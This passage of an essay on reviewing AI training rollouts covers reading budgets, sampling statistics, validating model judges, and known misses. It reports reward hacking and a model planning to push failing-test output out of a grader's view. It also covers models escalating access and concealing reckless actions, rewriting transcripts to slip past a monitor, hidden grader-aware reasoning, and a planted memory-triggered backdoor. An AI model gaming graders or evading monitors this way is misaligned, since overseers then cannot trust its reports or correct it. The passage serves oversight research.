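The comparison is rough. Models split text into tokens differently, so the same game might come to more or fewer than 50,000 tokens with another model. A person can skip repetitive board updates, but may get through unfamiliar code far more slowly than the average reading speed. The price also covers only one pass with one set of questions, so a reviewer who later thinks of a new question may have to pay for another pass, unless the first one recorded the answer.

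The choice of model matters more than any of this. At the 2024 prices in Clio's cost estimate, reading the same run would cost about $40. Cheaper models can miss more cases, as GPT-5 Nano did on the shorter examples in Quan and colleagues' test, so a team could have a cheap model read everything and a stronger one reread a sample. If the stronger model finds many cases that the cheap one missed, the savings aren't worth it.

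Even machine reading becomes expensive for the largest runs. If the 100 million rollouts that Reflection AI generated averaged 10,000 tokens each, reading them all would cost $8 million at Fable 5.2's price. A commercial developer would probably read a sample, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, and would then face the same questions as a human reader about how to choose it.

### A week for one reviewer

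A reviewer with a 40-hour week might have 30 hours for reading and spend the rest writing up findings, revising rubrics and talking with the people who maintain the environments. The hypothetical budget below assumes that most rollouts are fairly short or that the reviewer reads them selectively, starting with the task and the grader.

| Task | Hours | Minutes per rollout | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
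| Random rollouts | 10 | 12 | 50 |
| Rollouts that a judge flagged | 8 | 15 | 32 |
| Rollouts that the judge passed | 8 | 6 | 80 |
| Rollouts from repaired environments | 4 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | | 192 |

A reviewer can read about 2,900 words in twelve minutes. The ten hours of random reading would cover fewer than four Diplomacy games in full, so the reviewer would have to work mainly from summaries.

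It makes sense to do the random reading at the start of the week, before looking at any flagged rollouts, because someone who has just read 32 suspected hacks will be primed to see more. Reading 50 random rollouts gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in about 6% of rollouts. Over twelve weeks, the total of 600 rollouts gives the same chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 0.5% of them, but only if it was present throughout. The first ten weeks of reading don't help to find a hack that first appears in week eleven.

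Flagged rollouts take longest because the reviewer has to decide whether each one really is a case, and often what to do about it. If the judge flags more than 32 a week, a reviewer who wants to measure its precision should draw the 32 at random. If 24 of them are true cases, the estimated precision is 75%, with a 95% range from about 58% to 87%. That range is wide, but it is enough to tell a useful judge from a useless one. The reviewer could spend part of the time on the judge's most confident flags, which are more likely to lead to a fix, as long as these are left out of the precision estimate.

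Checking a rollout that the judge passed can be quicker, since the reviewer only has to look for one known behaviour. Eighty checks without a single miss are still consistent with the behaviour being present in up to 3.7% of the rollouts that the judge passed, or up to 370 in a week with 10,000 passed rollouts. Eight hours a week can therefore show that a judge is missing many cases of a common behaviour, but not that it catches nearly all cases of a rare one. A team can pool results from several weeks if the rubric and the judge stay the same and the model's behaviour hasn't changed much. If the team rewrites its rubric every week, it never gets enough checks to know how well the judge works.

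After a fix, the number of rollouts to reread depends on how common the fault was. As in stratified sampling, 14 new rollouts are enough to show a hack that still occurs in 20% of an environment's rollouts, but 59 are needed if it occurs in 5%. The 30 in the budget could therefore cover checks on two repairs of common faults, or about half the check on one repair of a rarer fault. A text search or a judge can look for the old hack with less human effort, but a reader may also notice what the model does instead, which could be a legitimate solution or a new shortcut that the judge was not set up to detect.

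The way reviewers divide their hours should change during a run. In the first days, or after a batch of new environments arrives, there may be no judge worth checking, and nearly all the time should go to random and stratified reading. Once someone finds a hack that is spreading, flagged rollouts and repairs will take up most of the time for a while. Reviewers may let this become permanent, because each flag looks urgent and most random rollouts are dull. A minimum number of random reads per week protects against this.

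A single reviewer also has no check on their judgement. Because readers disagree so much, two people who each have this budget should probably read some of the same rollouts. If they share 10 of their 50 random rollouts, they still cover 90 different ones.

### Whether people should read more

Judging by Anthropic's figures, a large developer can train a model on millions of rollouts while its experts read a few hundred transcripts closely, though there are good reasons to read more of them that way.

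People tend to check only what models report, which leaves out problems the models missed. In the Opus 5 review, a person examined the noteworthy claims that models made about the 400 full transcripts. That person would probably notice if a model invented a problem, but would receive no claim to check if it missed one, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the retrieved patch in *Hodoscope*. Additional human hours are therefore most useful on rollouts that no model has flagged.

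Another reason is that the models reading the transcripts are often closely related to the model under review. Opus 4.7 summarised the training of Opus 4.8, which in turn summarised the training of Opus 5. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that when most evaluators come from one model family, their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. If a habit seems normal to both models, the reading model won't flag it in a summary or rating. A developer can reduce this problem by adding another company's model as a second reader, but may not want to send its training data to a competitor. Models from different companies may also share blind spots. People have blind spots too, but theirs are less likely to match the model's.

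Models can also copy earlier conclusions. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review the draft assessment of Opus 4.8, it had to tell the model not to look at previous reviews. Without that instruction, the model found its own review of the Opus 4.7 card in the company's internal messages and wrote a very similar one. A model summarising training transcripts could likewise repeat last month's findings if it had access to them, and researchers could mistake the repetition for confirmation.

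Cost is a weak reason not to hire a few more readers. A full-time reviewer at $100 an hour costs $4,000 a week, which is probably small compared with the computing cost of a commercial run. Finding a fault in the first week can save much more than that.

The main reason to delegate is that adding readers only slowly improves the chance of finding something rare. Ten reviewers with the budget above would read 500 random rollouts a week, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with a prevalence of 0.6%. Grader speculation in Opus 4.8 was six times rarer, so one reviewer would need about 3,000 random reads for a 95% chance of seeing a single case. At 12 minutes each, those reads would take 600 hours, or more than a year at ten hours a week, and by then the model would have been released and replaced.

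More human reading wouldn't necessarily improve the review. People miss cases, disagree about definitions and get tired, and they can't apply a revised definition to 100,000 old rollouts overnight. Models can also do checks that people find tedious. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare the draft assessment of Opus 5 with internal records. The comparison showed that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them, and that it left out how Opus 5 behaves when directing other agents. Anthropic then revised the text.

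Evidence on how much time the tools save is limited. Transluce's demonstration on SWE-rebench took about 15 minutes for 200 successful runs. Reading those runs by hand at 12 minutes each would have taken 40 hours, or 160 times as long. But nobody tested that comparison, and the 15 minutes wouldn't cover confirming every finding or looking for missed cases. Hodoscope's 6- to 23-fold saving is better measured, but it covers only the reading needed to find a first case, not the time needed to count the behaviour afterwards or work out whether the environment caused it.

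A fairer test would give two groups of reviewers the same run, with known faults, and the same number of hours. One group would have only a transcript viewer and text search, while the other could also use summaries and judges. Counting the faults each group found and the false reports each made would show how much reviewers accomplish in an hour with and without the tools. A developer with an old run and a list of the faults it eventually fixed could do this test in a week.

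## What reviews have missed and how to estimate what remains

A team that samples sensibly and validates its judges can still miss something important. Every way of choosing rollouts has gaps, and layered summaries lose rare events, but some of the best-documented misses had other causes. In some cases, the transcripts never contained the evidence. In others, the evidence was there, but a shortened record left it out, someone read it and thought it normal, or only a count across many rollouts would have revealed it.

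### The exposed reasoning

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the reward code in some training environments access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The error affected about 8% of training episodes, all of them in operating graphical software, office tasks, and a small set of science, engineering and mathematics environments.

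Developers try to hide a model's reasoning from graders so that the reasoning stays honest. If a grader lowers the reward because the model wrote that it would fake a result, training discourages the model from writing such things but may not stop the faking. If the faking continues, later transcripts make the model's behaviour look better than it is.

Reading rollouts may not reveal an error like this, because a transcript contains the reasoning and the score whether or not the grader saw the reasoning. To find the error, a reviewer needs the exact input the grader received, which many logs don't include.

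The same error had already affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released before it disclosed the error in April 2026. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that a separate, earlier error had exposed reasoning in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, near the end of training. A reader commenting on the post adds that the exposure also affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8.

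Redwood Research argues that someone who inspected 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error, provided they knew that graders should not see reasoning. If 8% of inputs contain the reasoning, a random sample of 100 would include none of these only about once in 4,000 tries, and a sample of 36 is enough for a 95% chance of including at least one. But a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of including a case of the smaller error.

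A better check for rare exposure is to change only the reasoning in a saved rollout and run the grader again. If the score moves by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader is probably receiving the reasoning. Redwood Research suggests doing this on random rollouts, but exposure usually depends on the environment's code, so it makes sense to test a few rollouts from every environment before the run starts. This would find a fault in a tiny environment as easily as in a large one. The test would miss a grader that receives the reasoning but doesn't use it, so it is still worth reading some of the inputs directly.

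It is unclear how much harm the exposure did. One commenter argued that it did none, because a grader that checks whether an office task is complete would not base its score on the model's reasoning. But Anthropic says the reward code sometimes included preference models, which score a response by how much people would like it. A preference model could easily give a lower score when the reasoning states a plan to cheat.

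Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep things out of that reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, a test where a model tries to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when using long written reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error alone can't easily explain this rise, because Opus 4.6 trained with the same error and scored near zero. The Redwood Research post also expresses doubt that these accidents are the main reason Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do.

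### Reasoning about graders that never reaches the text

Even when the grader works correctly, a model may not write down everything that influences its answer. The review of Opus 4.8's training transcripts found written speculation about graders in roughly 0.1% of episodes. Anthropic also looked for reasoning about graders in the model's activations.

The researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and recorded the activations at 50 random tokens in each. They used part of a natural language autoencoder to convert these activations into short text descriptions. A Claude-based classifier then judged whether each description was about a grader or a scoring rubric. In around 5% of episodes, it found reasoning about grading even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

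A second classifier judged whether the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader, and found this in 0.5% of all the sampled episodes. That figure includes episodes whose prompts mention grading, many of which Anthropic thinks may be harmless, and it isn't restricted to unwritten reasoning. Comparing it with the 0.1% from the transcripts therefore doesn't show that the model leaves four-fifths of its gaming unwritten.

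The 5% could also be too low, because 50 tokens are a small part of a long episode. If the model represents a grader at only 1% of an episode's tokens, 50 random tokens have about a 40% chance of including one of them, so the method would miss most such episodes. The 5% could also be too high, because the classifier could wrongly flag any of the 50 descriptions from an episode. If it wrongly flagged only one description in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 4.9% of episodes with no such awareness. Anthropic has some confidence from other early experiments that the awareness isn't just an artifact of the autoencoder, but it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates.

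Opus 4.8 did write such thoughts early in training. In a task that asked it to add a post to a business's social media schedule, it listed four conditions that "the grader" would probably check, though nothing in the task clearly indicated that anyone was grading. Anthropic saw no clear cases of similar reasoning in the final model. The habit may have faded, or the model may have stopped writing it down. The internal measurements can't show which happened, because the 5% is an average over training and Anthropic warns that it may not represent the final model. Measuring early and late checkpoints separately on the same prompts would be more informative.

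Two other findings suggest that the gap between text and activations isn't limited to graders. When asked to describe an image that wasn't there, Opus 4.8 made up a description. Its reasoning never mentioned that the image was missing, but a feature associated with missing attachments was active. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down.

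Reviewers who have only saved transcripts can't measure any of this. They can still catch the invented image description, because the transcript shows that there was no image, but they can't tell whether the model internally represented the image as missing. Transcript review is therefore better for establishing what a model did than for explaining why.

### Goblins and other small habits

Mentions of goblins were visible in the output of OpenAI's models before the company clearly noticed them in November 2025, after it had launched GPT-5.1 and users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

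OpenAI didn't find this alarming at the time. A few months later, it saw a larger rise with GPT-5.4 and compared the frequency between groups of users. The "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as other responses.

OpenAI then used its coding agent Codex to compare training outputs with the creature words to outputs from the same task without them. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. The fault was a small preference that repeated across many comparisons, so a person who read only one of those outputs would have seen a playful metaphor with a good score, which was what the reward was supposed to encourage.

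OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first clearly saw the pattern. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins and filtered out training data with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed that it mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

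OpenAI describes how the tic could sustain itself. The reward makes it more common in rollouts, and developers reuse some rollouts as examples for later models to imitate. The tic can then spread even where the original reward doesn't apply. A search of such examples for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a reviewer who counts words still has to read some of the uses in context.

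A team could search for such habits before anyone notices one. For every common word or phrase, it could compare the share of rollouts that contain it at the start and end of training, then check whether outputs with the phrase receive higher rewards than other outputs for the same prompt. Testing so many phrases would require a correction for chance findings, and the search would also flag ordinary improvements, such as a phrase that helps with mathematics. Still, a reviewer could read a list of the hundred fastest-growing phrases in a few minutes, and "goblin" would have stood out on it.

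### What a label or a shortened record leaves out

Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on reward hacks it already knew about. In one, a model tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, which would have been a hack if it had worked. The monitor classed this as "wasted / inefficient tool usage", which is accurate but leaves out the purpose of the action. Someone who saw only that label would have no reason to open the transcript.

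The researchers noticed this miss only because they knew the right answer in advance. In an ordinary review, readers would have judged the action mildly inefficient, and a later model might have found a version of the trick that worked.

Models can also push evidence out of the part of a transcript that a grader reads. During internal use of Opus 4.8, a language model that read only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript checked whether the agent had finished its work. This grader kept sending the agent back because it saw evidence of failing tests. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 opened the script behind the grader's messages and decided that the grader was wrong. It then planned to stop writing words such as "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier ones out of the grader's view. Anthropic's monitoring caught this.

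Keeping only the end of a transcript can lose evidence even when no model is trying to hide it, so varying which parts a cheap reader sees is safer.

People can also miss connections between findings when they write up a review. When Mythos Preview reviewed the draft assessment of Opus 4.8, it noted that Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped early and presented this as a principled limit, and that interpretability work reportedly suggested the model was aware of taking a shortcut. The draft discussed these in separate sections without clearly connecting them, so readers would have had to notice for themselves that a user complaint and a finding about activations might concern the same behaviour.

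### Behaviour that someone saw and accepted

Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked the environments for possible reward hacks and fixed many problems, but it knows that some faulty environments got through. While monitoring the training, Anthropic saw reward hacking of a kind it had seen in earlier runs, and saw the model escalate its access within its execution environment when something blocked it.

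Anthropic then began to use the model internally. Early versions sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases seemed to cover up what they had done. The company now writes that it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when internal use began. The training transcripts had raised some concern, but it wasn't clear how the behaviour would carry over to real use.

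The warning signs were in the reviewed material, so better sampling wouldn't have helped much. The reviewers lacked a good estimate of how serious those signs were. Familiarity may have contributed, since a hack that did little harm in the last model is easy to accept in the next, even if the next is far more capable. Anthropic thinks the reckless behaviour was mainly an accidental generalisation that it wouldn't expect to see directly in training. If so, even an attentive reader might not have predicted it.

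The misbehaviour was discovered after the model had been deployed internally and some external pilot users had access to early versions. Anthropic responded by adding environments that tempt the model to take more access than it should, clean up destructively or go beyond its task, and that penalise it for doing so. Some of these environments begin after the misbehaviour has happened and train the model to admit it. The most severe incidents all involved versions that predated some of the most effective changes to training.

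As a simple precaution, reviewers can write down why each accepted behaviour seemed harmless and what evidence would change that view. A note such as "Seen in the last model, no effect in use" is reasonable, but reviewers have to check it again when a new model gets more access or works longer without supervision.

Monitors can also be too permissive. In Anthropic's test, the monitor missed one of the known hacks because an inoculation prompt allowed it. Inoculation prompts tell the model during training that a certain hack is allowed, so that a model that learns the hack is less likely to start misbehaving more broadly. To count hacks in such an environment, a judge has to compare the behaviour with what the designer wanted, even if the prompt permits it.

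### Whether related models share blind spots

When one Claude model reviews another, it might deliberately cover for the other model, or it might miss a problem that looks normal to both. Most of Anthropic's published checks concern deliberate cover-ups, and their results are fairly reassuring.

Anthropic ran several small tests of whether a model acting as a monitor would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. The scenarios probably weren't very realistic, and Opus 4.6 did most of the grading. Researchers also spent tens of hours rereading transcripts from important settings by hand. They selected a substantial minority of these through random samples, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign that a model had tampered with scores.

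Another test measured whether grading models favour Claude. Anthropic told a grading model that a transcript came either from Claude or from another company's model, and compared the scores. The transcripts came from a smaller model that wasn't among those tested. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias. Opus 4.7, which summarised and rated Opus 4.8's training rollouts, was slightly but significantly more lenient when told that Claude had written the transcript. The bias was small on a ten-point scale, so it probably didn't change many ratings.

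But a grader can pass this test and still share blind spots with the model whose transcripts it reads, because the test changes only the name on the transcript. If both models treat copying a patch from a project's history as routine, the grader will miss the problem whichever model is named as the author.

A model that reviews another model's transcripts is likely to share some of its blind spots. Developers train new models partly on transcripts from older ones, as Anthropic did early in Mythos Preview's training, so a new model can pick up habits from the older model that later reviews it. The habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models may have spread in much the same way. A reviewer that constantly uses a phrase itself may not flag it.

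Experiments also show that model judges make systematic errors. Wong and colleagues penalised reward hacking with real monitors and with simulated ones that made random errors. Simulated monitors with accuracies of 70% and 90% matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. In the runs with a language model as judge, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the judge was slightly worse at spotting those hacks. These results show that a model in training can exploit a judge's consistent mistakes. Showing that related models make the same mistakes would require a further comparison, between judges from the same family and judges from different families.

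Related models can, however, report problems in each other. Opus 4.7's summaries alerted researchers to Opus 4.8's speculation about graders, even though the finding was unflattering and the two models are closely related. Mythos Preview also criticised Anthropic's own account of Opus 4.8. But nobody can tell from these successes how many other problems looked normal to both the reviewing model and the model under review, because those problems would never have reached a summary.

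A direct test would give the same rollouts, with known faults, to two Claude models, a model from another company and a person. If the two Claude models miss the same faults more often than expected from their individual error rates, and more often than a Claude model and one of the other reviewers do, they share blind spots that the mixed pair doesn't. Until someone has run this test on the kind of rollouts under review, it is sensible to treat agreement between related models as weak confirmation.

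### Planting known cases

A team can estimate how much a review misses by planting known cases among the real rollouts. If it plants 50 hacks and the review finds 35 of them, recall is about 70%, with a 95% range from roughly 56% to 81%. If the review also confirms 28 real hacks, the true number is probably about 40 (28 / 0.7), or between 35 and 50 given the uncertainty in recall.

The planted rollouts should go in before the first summary, so that they test the whole process. If a reviewer adds them to the flagged transcripts instead, they measure only whether people recognise a hack that a model has already picked out. Readers shouldn't know which rollouts are planted. The team also needs to label the planted rollouts in a separate file and remove them afterwards, because rollouts sometimes become training examples for later models.

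Anthropic's test of its monitor is the most detailed published example. The monitor reliably detected every dataset that earlier studies had used to produce broad misalignment. It also detected about 90% of the tested reward hacks often enough that it would have rated them as severe issues if they had appeared in training. That 90% is a share of the kinds of hack, so it can't be used as the recall for individual rollouts. A monitor might detect a kind of hack often enough to raise an alarm and still miss many instances of it.

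Such a figure is more precise when the team plants more cases. Detecting 9 out of 10 would be consistent with a true detection rate from about 56% to nearly 100%, while detecting 90 out of 100 would narrow the range to between 82% and 95%.

The monitor's misses are more useful to a reviewer than its overall rate. It had trouble with hacks that complete only the part of a task that the grader checks, and with wrong answers stated confidently enough to convince the grader. These resemble ordinary laziness and error. A review that scores 90% on obvious tampering could do much worse in a run where the most common hack is skipping the ungraded work.

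Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to rewrite detected transcripts to make them harder to catch. With one attempt, detection fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. The 40% result is more relevant to teams that do penalise hacks with their monitor.

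The company corrected its description of this test three days after publication to make clear that it had tested one key component, not the whole monitoring system. Other components might catch some of what this one missed, but a later stage, such as a summary or a human decision, might also drop some of what it detected.

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a whole model instead of planting single transcripts. In its most recent exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only after several sessions had shared the same memory file. The company's alignment audit, which tests a finished model's behaviour, didn't detect the problem, though audits had succeeded in three earlier exercises. The tools that monitor training did flag the data used to create the model. This is evidence that reading training data can catch problems that later tests miss, at least when the data openly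 contains the bad behaviour.

Planted cases are limited to faults that somebody has thought of. A team can reduce this problem by reusing real faults that earlier reviews found late or by accident. For example, outputs that mention goblins would have been good cases to plant when reviewing OpenAI's next model.

### Rereading what nobody flagged

A random sample of unflagged rollouts can reveal faults that no one thought to plant. Anthropic spent hours manually rereading transcripts, which served this purpose, and found few important false negatives. But without a count of the random transcripts and the misses among them, we can't calculate a miss rate.

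If researchers reread 100 random unflagged transcripts and find no missed problems, up to 3% of the unflagged rollouts could still have problems. Rereading can therefore show that a review misses something common, but not that it has caught everything rare. The same is true of the weekly checks on rollouts that a judge passed.

A second reading is of little use unless it differs from the first. A reviewer who rereads the same summary will miss whatever it left out, so the reviewer should read the full transcripts for at least part of the sample. It also helps to mix in some flagged rollouts and hide all earlier verdicts from the reviewer.

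For a few rollouts, reviewers should also check records outside the transcript, including the grader's exact input and the environment version. A reviewer who had done this for 36 random Mythos Preview episodes would probably have found the exposed reasoning, if they knew what to look for.

### Comparing two independent reviews

If two people or teams review the same run separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how much both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

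Suppose review A finds 12 types of problem, review B finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 types. Review A found 6 of the 10 types on B's list, or 60%. If B's list is a fair sample of all the types in the run, then A found about 60% of them all, and its 12 types imply a total of 12 / 0.6 = 20. In general,

N = (a × b) / m

where a and b are the numbers that each review found, and m is the number that both found. Here that is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, which leaves 4 types that neither review found.

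| | B found it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found it | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| A missed it | 4 | 4 (estimated) | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

With lists this short, one item can change the estimate a lot. An overlap of 5 would have given an estimated total of 24, with 7 types still unknown, while an overlap of 7 would have given about 17, with 2 unknown. The estimate also depends heavily on how the reviewers match their lists. "Reads the reference solution" and "copies code from the project's history" might be one type or two, and someone has to decide which before seeing how the choice affects the total.

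The formula assumes that finding a problem in one review doesn't make it more or less likely to turn up in the other. If one team reads mostly coding tasks and the other mostly office tasks, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. An overlap of 2, for example, would give an estimate of 60 types.

The opposite error occurs when both reviews tend to find the same easy problems and miss the same hard ones. Their overlap is then larger than it would be by chance, which makes the reviews look more complete than they are.

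For example, suppose that a run has 40 types of problem, 10 obvious and 30 subtle. Review A finds 8 of the obvious types and 4 of the subtle ones. Review B finds 7 obvious and 3 subtle. If their finds are independent within each group, the expected overlap is 10 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6 among the obvious types and 30 × (4/30) × (3/30) = 0.4 among the subtle ones, or 6 in all. The two reviews again have lists of 12 and 10 with 6 in common, so the formula again estimates 20 types in total, which implies that 4 were missed, when the reviews have actually missed 24.

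The three numbers don't distinguish these two runs, so the total of 20 is better read as a minimum whenever the reviews are likely to share blind spots, as two reviews by related models may. It helps to make the reviews as different as possible. One could start from model summaries and the other from random transcripts that a person reads in full, or the second review could use a model from another company. If each new review finds as many problems as before but the two overlap less, the earlier estimate was probably too low.

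The estimate doesn't include problems that neither method can detect. For example, if both teams work only from transcripts, neither will find that the grader can read the model's reasoning, so that problem won't be among the 4 that the formula adds.
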